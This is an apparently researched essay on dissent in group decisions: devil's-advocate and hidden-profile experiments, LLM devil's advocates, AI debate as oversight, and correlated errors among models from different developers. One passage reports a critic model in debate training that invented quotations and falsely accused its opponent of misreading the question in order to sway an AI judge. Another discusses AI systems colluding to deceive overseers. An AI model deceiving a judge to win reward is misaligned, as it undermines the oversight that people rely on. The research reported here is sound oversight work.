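The psychologist Charlan Nemeth suspected that the benefit of dissent depends on whether the dissenter is sincere. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), she describes two experiments published in 2001 that kept the arguments identical and changed only what people knew about the person making them.

One experiment concerned a personal injury case. Four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight ranges, from "$1 to $75,000" up to "over $525,000". Everyone started below $150,000. The computer supplied all the messages that participants thought were coming from the others. In these messages, two of the others agreed with the participant. The third also agreed, or argued for a high award, either as his own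 opinion or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate.

Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Nemeth's team counted how many of these were original rather than paraphrases of what the participants had read, and noted which side each one supported. People who had faced a sincere dissenter generally had the most original thoughts and considered both sides about equally. People who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts defending their initial position.

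Nemeth concludes that a devil's advocate makes people more convinced that they were right all along, but the comparison she describes is with people who faced a sincere dissenter. It shows that assigned dissent works less well than sincere dissent, not that a group would do better without any opposition. The case also had no correct award, so balanced thinking doesn't necessarily mean a better decision.

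The other experiment tested whether people would respond better to a devil's advocate if they knew what she really thought. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again by computer, and an accomplice typed in objections from a script. In one version she was a sincere dissenter. In the other three she was a devil's advocate whose own view was unknown, known to be the opposite of what she argued, or known to be the same. Participants then listed as many solutions as they could. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that people who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more solutions, and more creative ones, than people who had faced any of the three devil's advocates. It made no difference what the devil's advocate really believed.

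The most surprising comparison is between the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate who was known to agree with her script. They used the same words, and everyone knew that both believed what they argued. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked one of them to play a role. This supports the suspicion that calling George Ball a devil's advocate made it easier for Lyndon Johnson to ignore Ball's arguments, although Johnson knew Ball well and the participants only read a stranger's comments for eight rounds.

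Nemeth suggests two reasons for the difference. A sincere dissenter shows courage by opposing the group, which leads the others to consider that they may be wrong. People also see no point in trying to persuade someone who is playing a role and can't change position. Nemeth's experiments don't separate these explanations. If courage explains the difference, a safe and comfortable dissenter should have less effect, even when sincere. That would fit Thomson's account of doubters whose colleagues routinely invite their objections.

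In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) compared sincere and assigned dissent among 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. They formed groups of three in which everyone preferred the same option or one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured whether the groups mainly sought information that supported the option they already favoured. Real disagreement did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did. Confidence seems to explain part of the effect, presumably because people who feel sure see less need to look for evidence against their answer.

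Sincere and assigned dissent may work best together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) examined the tendency to put more money into a losing project. Groups made several decisions about dividing money between two options, and the tendency was weaker in groups that had both a real difference of opinion and a devil's advocate. Perhaps the devil's advocate made it easier for a real minority to keep objecting, though the result alone can't establish that.

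### Hidden profiles

Neither of Nemeth's experiments used a task with a right answer. To test whether dissent helps groups find the right answer, psychologists use a task called the hidden profile. Each group member gets some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The shared facts make a poor option look best, and the group can find the best option only by pooling the private facts. Both Vav and Israel's devil's advocate had only part of the case before the Hamas attack, much like members of such a group.

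Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the task in 1985. In their study, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did when the facts were divided among members. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod published a meta-analysis of 65 studies, which confirmed that groups find it very difficult to choose the best option when the facts are divided. Groups spend much of their time discussing what everyone already knows. Members also tend to repeat facts that support their own preference, and some groups decide by comparing preferences without discussing the evidence.

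Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested whether a dissenter helps even when he is wrong. Groups of three students had to choose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good qualities and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student's information sheet listed only some of these qualities: three good and three bad for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each of the others. Most students therefore started out preferring one of the worse candidates. The experimenters asked for these preferences before forming groups with different amounts of disagreement.

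| Group members' views before the discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the facts from the start | 19 of 19 (100%) |

A dissenter who favored the best candidate helped most, although he had no more information than anyone else and couldn't prove his case alone. His preference kept the group discussing that candidate long enough for the other members to mention facts that only they knew.

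Groups in which everybody was wrong also did better if their members disagreed. Disagreement made discussions longer and fuller. Across all groups with dissent, discussions averaged about 26 minutes and covered 71% of the available facts, compared with about 15 minutes and 54% in groups without dissent. In one group without dissent, members told each other whom they preferred, found that they agreed, and chose without mentioning a single fact about any candidate.

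This is the best evidence that a wrong dissenter can be useful, but it is not strong. If one more of the 28 unanimous groups had found the best pilot, the advantage of wrong dissent would no longer have been statistically significant. Stasser and Titus looked for the same benefit in 1985 and did not find it. Groups in which they tried to create disagreement solved the task 12% of the time, against 24% for the others. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think this was because the attempt usually failed. At most 15 of 57 groups had the intended pattern of preferences. In a 2002 study by some of the same researchers as the pilot experiment, a single dissenter made hardly any difference to the solution rate.

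The advantage of having a member who was right is much larger, but the experimenters could not choose who would prefer the best candidate. The few students who did may have been better at judging evidence, which could explain part of the advantage. Every group also knew that one candidate was clearly the best and that its task was to find him, whereas a cabinet usually doesn't know whether any option is clearly the best.

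An assigned dissenter can help with hidden profiles too. Roberto (2012), in *Devil's Advocates*, describes a study in which he and two colleagues used a murder mystery that Stasser had designed. In some groups, they told one member to question assumptions and encourage the others to think differently. These groups did much better than groups without a devil's advocate. Roberto and his colleagues didn't watch the discussions, so they can't say how the devil's advocates helped.

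### Why the results differ

Most of the apparent conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Schweiger and his colleagues compared assigned dissent with a search for consensus, Roberto compared it with ordinary discussion, and Nemeth compared it mainly with sincere dissent. An assigned dissenter can be better than no dissenter but worse than a sincere one. *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract in Business Standard from a book on group decisions, does not strongly endorse devil's advocates, on the grounds that they do far less for a group than people who really disagree. That is a good reason to prefer sincere dissenters when they are available, but not to drop the devil's advocate when everybody agrees.

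The researchers also measured different things. Judges in the management experiments scored finished plans, while Nemeth counted thoughts and ideas. Someone who lists ten original solutions may still choose a bad one, and a group can write a sounder plan without any original ideas by correcting the errors a critic found. In a later experiment with students, *Group-level integrative complexity*, Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues found that dissent helped groups distinguish more perspectives, while stopping to recapitulate the discussion step by step helped them combine those perspectives. Dissent may therefore help more early in a decision than at the end.

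"Devil's advocate" also meant different things in the two literatures. In Schweiger's groups, several people worked out a critique and defended it in conversation. Nemeth's devil's advocate was one person typing lines from a script that stayed the same whatever the others wrote. The script was necessary to keep the arguments identical, but a good devil's advocate would have answered people's replies. Nemeth thinks a more demanding version can work. She told Schlitz that the investment firm Finchwood Capital's written counter-cases, which are more thorough than anything done in her experiments, are "about as close as you could get" to having a real dissenter.

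Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry give a meeting structure as well as dissent, as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out, and the structure may account for part of the benefit in the management experiments. People who have to write down their assumptions and divide up the work may plan better even if nobody objects. Testing this would require a third set of groups that followed an equally detailed procedure without the opposition.

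### From students to rulers

Experience in business doesn't seem to remove the benefits of disagreement. The middle managers in the 1989 study responded to debate much as the business students had, and Schulz-Hardt's employees and managers searched for more balanced information when they really disagreed. The difference between a laboratory group and a ruler's advisers is probably a bigger problem for applying these results to presidents than the use of students as subjects.

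Most of these groups consisted of equals who had to decide together. A ruler can decide alone, and the people who disagree with him depend on him for their jobs. Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013) reports a laboratory experiment by management researcher Ethan Burris, which indicated that leaders often react badly to suggestions that their preferred plan might have problems. In the pilot experiment, students received nine euros and a chance of winning a music voucher if their group chose correctly, so they had reason to welcome a fact that changed their minds. A president who has announced a policy may lose support by changing it, so he may resist an argument that would have persuaded the students.

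A leader's manner can also suppress existing dissent. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite research on groups whose leader had information pointing to the wrong option. These groups chose better when the leader invited participation than when the leader was directive. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that directive leaders may discourage people from voicing different opinions, which would make the benefit of disagreement depend partly on the leader.

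The experiments are also too short to show some of the most important effects. A group that meets for half an hour has no time to get used to its dissenter, as Johnson did to Ball. Practice improved the results in the 1989 study, but those managers had not spent years hearing the same colleague oppose the same policy. The loss of goodwill could also grow over time, because officials, unlike experimental subjects, have to carry out decisions they are unhappy with.

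Research on lasting teams avoids some of these problems. A 2012 meta-analysis by Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn covered 116 studies of conflict within groups. On average, disagreement about the work had little relation to performance. The relation was more favourable in top management teams, and where such disagreement didn't go along with personal hostility. But most of this evidence is correlational, so it is open to the same doubts as comparisons between presidents. A team may disagree productively because its members are already good at their jobs.

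Laboratory experiments may underestimate the value of sincere dissent. Nemeth gave her sincere and assigned dissenters the same script, but outside the laboratory sincere dissenters often know more about their case and work harder on it. Ball worked at night on his memorandum of October 1964, and an official whom Johnson had simply told to argue the other side might not have made that effort.

A ruler can appoint a devil's advocate at any time, but to get sincere dissent he has to find someone who already disagrees. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recommend putting people with different opinions on a committee, but admit that this is hardly possible for a board that makes many decisions with the same members. A cabinet has the same difficulty, because its members may disagree about taxes and all support the same war, and the president can't replace them for each question. He could bring in an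 outsider who opposes the war, as George's custodian would, or fall back on a devil's advocate.

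## Experiments with AI as devil's advocate and debater

A language model can play devil's advocate at any meeting without the career risk a person might face for objecting. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, made a first attempt to test whether such a devil's advocate improves group decisions. They had 120 online groups of two or three people predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group received a recommendation from a separate prediction program. The researchers had deliberately trained this program on skewed data, so it was right in 66% of all cases but in only 48% of those involving Black defendants with few previous crimes.

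The devil's advocate, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, came in four versions. It argued against either the program's recommendation or the majority's opinion, and it either asked a few questions at the start or took part throughout. Only the version that argued against the program's recommendation throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a devil's advocate. Arguing against the majority, as human devil's advocates traditionally do, had no significant effect. The positive result is fragile because it was the best of four and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The gain also came mainly from ordinary cases rather than those where the program was least reliable.

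People in the most accurate condition rated their own performance lowest and valued their teammates' information less than people without a devil's advocate did. A manager who chose between AI tools by asking staff how the meeting had gone might therefore reject the one that helped. The devil's advocate also sometimes repeated itself, and some participants decided to ignore it.

### Choosing when to object

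Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, used a newer model, GPT-5, and let it judge when an objection would be useful. They recruited 414 people online and had them work in 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. The task was a hidden profile. Each member saw six ratings per candidate, including two that nobody else in the group had, and the members had to pool this private information to find the best candidate. A third of the groups had no AI. In another third, the model sent each member private messages, and in the rest it wrote to the whole group.

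The system worked as follows:

1. Every ten seconds, the software checked the chat for new messages.
2. When it found one, the model scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much they would help: a summary of the discussion, a nudge to a quiet member, and a devil's-advocate message proposing an alternative. The devil's advocate scored higher when members were agreeing quickly and nobody had raised an objection.
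3. If the highest score was above 70, the model wrote that message.
4. If somebody had posted in the meantime, the software discarded the message and started again.

The model had no access to the candidates' ratings or the correct choice. All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without AI (32.6%). With AI, 26 of 46 groups did so (56.5%), whether the messages were private or public. The effect is statistically significant, but the trial was too small to measure its size precisely.

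Devil's advocacy was one of the three interventions, so this gain can't be attributed to it alone. Nearly every participant saw a summary, and most also saw a devil's-advocate message. To separate the effects, the researchers would need groups that received only one kind of message.

Some results suggest that objections were not the main reason accuracy rose. A group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. They also sent about 60% more messages expressing agreement. When the model wrote to the whole group, members revealed more private facts about the best candidate (2.3 on average, against 1.7 without AI), which is consistent with the model keeping the discussion open. But private messages had no significant effect on the number of facts revealed, and accuracy rose just as much. Córdova and colleagues suggest that private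 messages may have helped groups turn the facts they already had into a unanimous vote, which is useful but nearly the opposite of what a devil's advocate is meant to do.

The members' information also pointed to different candidates, so most groups probably began in disagreement. A devil's advocate should matter most when everybody starts out preferring the same wrong option. Such groups almost always failed in the pilot experiment by Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues, and Córdova and colleagues propose them as a harder test for their system.

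### Rank and willingness to listen

These groups consisted of strangers with equal status. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) created a small hierarchy in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They divided 96 people in Korea into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors would decide whether the junior deserved a bonus, although the researchers paid everyone the same in the end. Each group had to promote a team leader and choose a contractor for an imaginary company. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one.

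Each group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, the AI posted a counterargument after every eight messages, usually as a question. In the other half it did the same, but the junior could also privately send it objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. Only the junior knew about this private channel. The researchers expected the channel to make juniors feel safer, because the seniors would not know that anybody disagreed.

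When the AI only offered counterarguments, juniors were more satisfied with the decision and felt less marginalised than in discussions without AI. One said that the AI's arguing back made the atmosphere more fluid. Juniors' psychological safety, meaning their sense that they could disagree without suffering for it, hardly changed. But when the AI could relay their own objections, their average rating for this fell to 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 in discussions without AI, and they felt they had less influence.

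The interviews suggest why. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. The junior lost nothing when the seniors ignored the AI's own counterarguments, but when they ignored an objection it had relayed, the junior saw his or her own argument dismissed and could not claim it without giving up anonymity. Some juniors also found it tiring to follow the public discussion while deciding what to tell the AI, and they had to wait for its next turn before their point appeared.

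Only twelve juniors tried each version, so the averages are rough. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had already reported greater satisfaction among 12 groups that heard AI counterarguments. But the juniors' ratings in the two papers match, so both apparently describe the same groups, and the later paper does not confirm the earlier one.

The final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time. Neither task had a right answer, so this doesn't show that the groups chose badly, but people felt better about a process that the seniors still mostly controlled. An AI could provide that satisfaction at every meeting. James Thomson noticed the same satisfaction among officials who had listened to their domesticated dissenters on Vietnam.

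Designers working alone seem to have taken an AI's objections more seriously. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, a third of the students reviewed their work unaided, a third followed written prompts about conflicts between the people the site would affect, and a third received eight objections from a deliberately combative AI agent. After the agent objected that elderly residents might not use smartphones, one student changed a chatbot that answered every question into one that passed callers on to the city's call centre.

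Students who faced the agent edited an average of 1.9 ideas, against 0.5 for those who worked unaided. Those given written prompts edited 1.6, which was not significantly different from the agent's result. The agent seemed better at getting students to rewrite an idea instead of only adding detail, but this involved just six ideas from five students. No independent judge assessed whether the designs had improved, and none of the groups reported changing direction much. Some students felt more confident because the agent had "tested" their ideas, though its objections could not show how many residents shared those concerns.

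The agent also let students mark ideas they did not want it to criticise further, and 11 of the 15 did so. Several protected their plan to use a chatbot or AI. The students had already seen one round of objections and may have had good reasons, but a decision-maker with the same control could protect the assumption that most needs criticism.

### Debate before a judge

In AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, picks an answer. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so that a judge who couldn't answer the question alone could still tell which system was right.

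Early results were mixed, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The first tests used reading-comprehension questions, and short debates did not help judges who lacked full access to the text. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see. A year later, another team found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges in the same situation. But when the debaters had no information the judge lacked, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. Principals are often in the situation that favours debate, since their advisers have usually read things they haven't.

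Two recent experiments tested debate on people who held mistaken beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether factual claims about the disease were true, before and after questioning either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser. Carro and colleagues held debates on scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic airliners, and chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the subject. Each judge read only one debate, in which the model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides.

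| Subject | Correct judgments before and after a debate | Correct judgments before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Science and technology | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, and the single adviser did not. The gain in the second experiment looks larger than it is, because the judges started out less accurate than guessing, which would have been right half the time. About half of their gain only brought them up to that level.

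The single adviser was also an unusually bad one. The researchers assigned it the right answer or the wrong answer at random, and it argued for whichever it got. This makes for a fair comparison with a debate, in which one side is always wrong, but most people who consult an AI system expect it to be right much more often than half the time. Rahman and colleagues report the results separately for right and wrong advisers, so it is possible to estimate how reliable an adviser would have to be to match a debate. Judges were correct about 84% of the time after hearing an adviser who was right, and about 37% of the time after hearing one who was wrong. If an adviser is right with probability $p$, and judges respond to it in the same way, their accuracy is

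$$0.84\,p + 0.37\,(1-p)$$

When $p$ is about 0.7, this equals the 70% that judges achieved after a debate. On these figures, a principal would do better with one adviser who is right 90% of the time than with a debate. Debate is more useful as protection when he doesn't know whether he can trust the adviser, which is the problem Irving and his colleagues wanted to solve.

Debate can protect people from a misleading adviser. When a single adviser argued for a false answer to people who had started with the true one, about half of them abandoned the true answer. Judges with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with a single adviser, against 9% of debates. Sceptical judges improved after both, and for them the advantage of debate was too small to be statistically significant.

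### When the wrong side wins

After a debate, judges still chose the wrong side about 30% of the time in the experiment on COVID-19 and 42% of the time in the one on science and technology. In the second experiment, judges' confidence was informative, but those who said they were at least 75% confident were still wrong 26% of the time.

Accuracy after a debate rose to 65% when Carro and colleagues combined independent votes from groups of judges, giving more weight to confident votes. Letting the judges talk to each other after reading the debate did not improve accuracy. A principal who holds a debate might therefore ask a few aides to write down who they think won before anyone discusses it.

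Debate was less dependable when the judge was an AI system. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. Carro and colleagues then gave AI judges true or false beliefs about the subject and had them discuss the debates in panels. In panels made up of seven copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. The reverse was true in panels drawn from several models, where outnumbered judges gave up a wrong answer 27.8% of the time and a correct one 11.1% of the time. The mixed panels also had varied personas, which may explain part of the difference.

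In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky (2026) had one model propose solutions to programming and logic problems, whose answers a computer could check, and another model criticise them. Debate helped an AI judge when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge also checked the critic's claims. It made no difference in two pairings of models, where the judge did much less checking of its own once a critic appeared and treated the criticism as testimony to summarise.

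A judge that doesn't check the debaters' claims is easy to fool. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes the use of debate in training, where a model may learn to earn high marks from an AI judge without solving the problem. The paper reports that extra rounds of argument helped more when the judge was weaker. But it also describes a critic that stopped examining the mathematics and easily swayed the judge by routinely inventing quotations or falsely claiming that the other model had misread the question. A person could have caught an invented quotation in seconds by checking it against the solution.

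Elasky's conditions are also hard for a human principal to meet. A president can check a quotation but often can't check a claim about how Hanoi will respond to bombing. The researchers already knew the answer to every question in these debate experiments, but advisers who argue about the future may both be wrong.

### What a machine objection costs

A model can now write a page of objections in seconds, whereas Project Solarium took three teams about six weeks. Those objections may be useful even without an opponent to answer them. In Elasky's experiments, a single independent critique gave most of the benefit of a debate, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Rebuttal is much more valuable in Krishna and Morgan's model of biased experts, but those experts hide what they know for their own advantage, while Elasky's models worked on problems that the judge could also examine.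 Han and Martelaro's written prompts required even fewer resources and led to almost as many edits as their agent.

Using an AI system as devil's advocate may matter more for protecting people's careers than for saving money. An official who keeps objecting can lose his influence or his post, and Chiang and colleagues cite research in which people who played devil's advocate felt their place in the group was threatened. An AI system can take over the role without exposing anyone to these risks. Its objections also don't depend on anyone's courage, and Lee's experiment suggests that they can make someone junior feel less alone.

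But an AI system can base its objections only on the information it has. Without the evidence that the Israeli analyst Vav had about Hamas's exercises, a model could have warned of an attack only in general terms. Somebody still has to give the model the awkward facts, and that person may be as afraid to share them as before. Córdova's system dealt with this partly by prompting quiet members to speak, which is easier among strangers than among officials whose boss is listening.

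The main constraint on using a devil's advocate is now the reader's time. In Chiang's experiment, groups with the most effective devil's advocate wrote about 200 more words than groups without one. That is little extra work for a better decision, but a model can produce more objections than any decision-maker can examine, and people may become less attentive as the objections keep coming.

### Does anybody take it as sincere?

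Charlan Nemeth found that assigned dissent is less effective than sincere dissent at making people reconsider, even when the words are the same. Chiang and colleagues hoped that a language model might avoid this weakness by presenting "genuine opposing viewpoints", but they had instructed their model to object whatever the merits of the case. The other experiments also used models that were told to object or given a side to defend, so their dissent was assigned too, in the sense that matters to listeners.

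Both of Nemeth's explanations for this apply to a machine, because it shows no courage by objecting and can't be persuaded while its instructions tell it to object. The seniors in Lee's experiment noticed that the AI changed its position to oppose whatever the group was agreeing on, so they gave its arguments less weight. A few participants said they might have paid more attention if they had believed a person wrote the messages.

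The relayed objections are especially informative because each was written by a junior who held the view, but reached the seniors under the AI's name. An organisation that routes its employees' doubts through an AI system may therefore protect them but also make their doubts easier to dismiss.

On the other hand, assigned arguments can change minds. The judges in the debate experiments moved towards the truth although a machine had written both sides. One of Han and Martelaro's students said it was "just so hard not to think about these points", even though the students knew that the agent had made them up. Unlike the seniors, who could finish their task while ignoring the AI, these judges and students had no rank to defend and had to consider the arguments to do their task.

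None of these experiments presented the same objection under both a colleague's name and an AI system's name, so they can't show how much the AI label weakens an objection. Lee and colleagues recommend making this comparison. It would also be useful to test a model that objects only when its own assessment differs from the group's, because its objections would then be informative, as a sincere dissenter's are.

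The participants in all these studies were students or volunteers whose mistakes had no consequences outside the experiment, so governments and armed forces would need to measure the benefit for themselves. A ministry's announcement that it has adopted an AI red team doesn't show that its plans have improved. The ministry could test this by running a random half of its draft plans through the system, then asking reviewers to look for remaining flaws in all the plans without telling them which had been through it. It could also record how often an objection changed a plan, since the seniors in Lee's experiment heard plenty of objections and still usually got the decision they had wanted.

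## Measurements of how independent AI models from different developers are

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of the debates about science and technology, so neither side could correct a mistake that Claude always makes. A principal can try to avoid this problem by asking models from several developers. The benefit depends on how often those models make the same mistakes, which researchers have measured repeatedly since 2025.

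### Why consult several developers

The main argument for using models from several developers is that no single company then controls what the principal hears. A company might train its model to favour its own products or its owner's politics, and Collina and colleagues cite concern that developers already push users towards their political views. A government could also pressure a company, or an intruder could tamper with its model. A rival's model would probably not change in the same way, so a principal who compared the answers might notice. Developers also make different choices about data and training, which could give their models different weaknesses.

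Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI safety, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can prevent AI systems from colluding to deceive them. A joint deception fails if one system exposes it, and it would be hard to coordinate among systems with different designs, knowledge and aims, especially if they can't communicate freely. That may well be right, but AI advisers can make the same mistake without colluding, for example if they learned the same falsehood from the same textbook.

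### The effect of a common blind spot

Suppose each of three advisers misses a fatal flaw in a plan 30% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Now suppose that 20 of the 30 percentage points come from a blind spot common to all of them. In 20% of plans the flaw lies in the blind spot and nobody sees it. In the other 80%, each adviser misses the flaw one time in eight, which accounts for the remaining 10 points. The chance that all three miss it is then

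$$0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.125^3 \approx 0.202$$

| Number of advisers | All miss the flaw, if misses are independent | All miss the flaw, with the common blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 20.0% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 20.0% |

A second adviser is still worth having, but after the third, more advisers of the same kind add almost no benefit. Only an adviser without the shared blind spot can reduce the remaining 20%.

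The misses of any two of these advisers have a correlation of about 0.58, where 0 would mean that the misses are independent and 1 that the advisers always miss together. Researchers usually report this pairwise correlation, but it doesn't determine how often all the advisers miss the flaw. With the same 30% miss rate and correlation, three advisers could all miss it from 12.5% to about 21% of the time, depending on how their misses overlap.

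Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and measures joint failure. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 developers all gave wrong answers to the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of language models predicted only about 2%. Because the count is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but the pairwise correlations still underestimated how often all the models fail together.

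### Shared mistakes on questions with known answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This avoids treating two good models as similar merely because both are usually right. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards. On one, which had 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33%. On the other, which had 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

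Random choice is a weak baseline for judging how often models make the same mistake, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But a principal who relies on one model to catch another's mistakes is still unprotected when both choose the same tempting wrong answer.

On the smaller leaderboard, having the same developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points, while a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others over 5 points more often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

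Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that also takes account of how confident each model is in each option:

1. For each question, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, or how often the models would agree if each drew its answers at random according to its own probabilities.
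2. They calculate how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree, assuming that both spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.
3. They subtract this chance agreement from the observed agreement and divide the result by the most it could have been.

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

For example, two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time by chance. If they agree 80% of the time, they score about 0.42, whereas independent models would score 0.

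Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend.

Shared mistakes also make models less useful for checking each other. Kim and colleagues explain that a model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so it tends to overrate models weaker than itself. All nine judge models that Goel and colleagues tested gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after adjustment for accuracy.

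### Current models

Most of the models in those two papers are now out of date. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three developers. Each model picked the better of two answers to a prompt, for 400 pairs with a reference answer. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

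Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into a number of independent judges with the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. The three models were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Using several developers didn't seem to help on this test. Across six leading models, pairs from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, and pairs of Google's Gemini models had 0.40.

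Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which is sometimes wrong when three good judges all disagree with it. By a rough calculation, about 20 wrong reference answers among the 400 would produce a correlation of 0.56 even if the judges' real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random errors to the key made little difference, but they report this for ten weaker judges, who err so often that a few wrong labels hardly matter. Some reference answers for Chen's 17 mathematics problems may also be wrong.

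Results are similar on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) examines models that answer questions about images.

| Task | Advisers | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent advisers |
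|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the better answer (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Forecasting (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Rough estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | 30 | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| Questions about images (*Hidden Clones*) | 17 | 0.53 between model families | 2.9 |

The last column applies Hossain's formula to the forecasts, while *Hidden Clones* uses a different method, so its 2.9 is not strictly comparable.

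Of these tasks, forecasting is the closest to what a ruler wants from his advisers. But the high correlation between the models' errors is hard to interpret on its own, because even excellent forecasters will be wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. Comparing it with people's is more informative. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, according to research that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites, so the three models' errors were much more alike than people's are.

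Consulting other models is still better than asking one model again. On the rough estimates, repeated answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, which would make 30 of them worth about 1.1 independent advisers. Some pairs of models also make quite different errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors across 62 tasks, while eight other models averaged 0.90 with each other. But on the forecasting questions, Claude's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.74. A principal therefore can't assume that two models that are independent on one kind of question will be independent on another.

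### Whether to prefer weaker but more independent models

Even if stronger models err more alike, it would usually be a mistake for a principal to use weaker ones instead. Two independent advisers who each miss 30% of flaws will both miss the same 9%, whereas two who each miss 8%, with a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, will both miss slightly under 5%.

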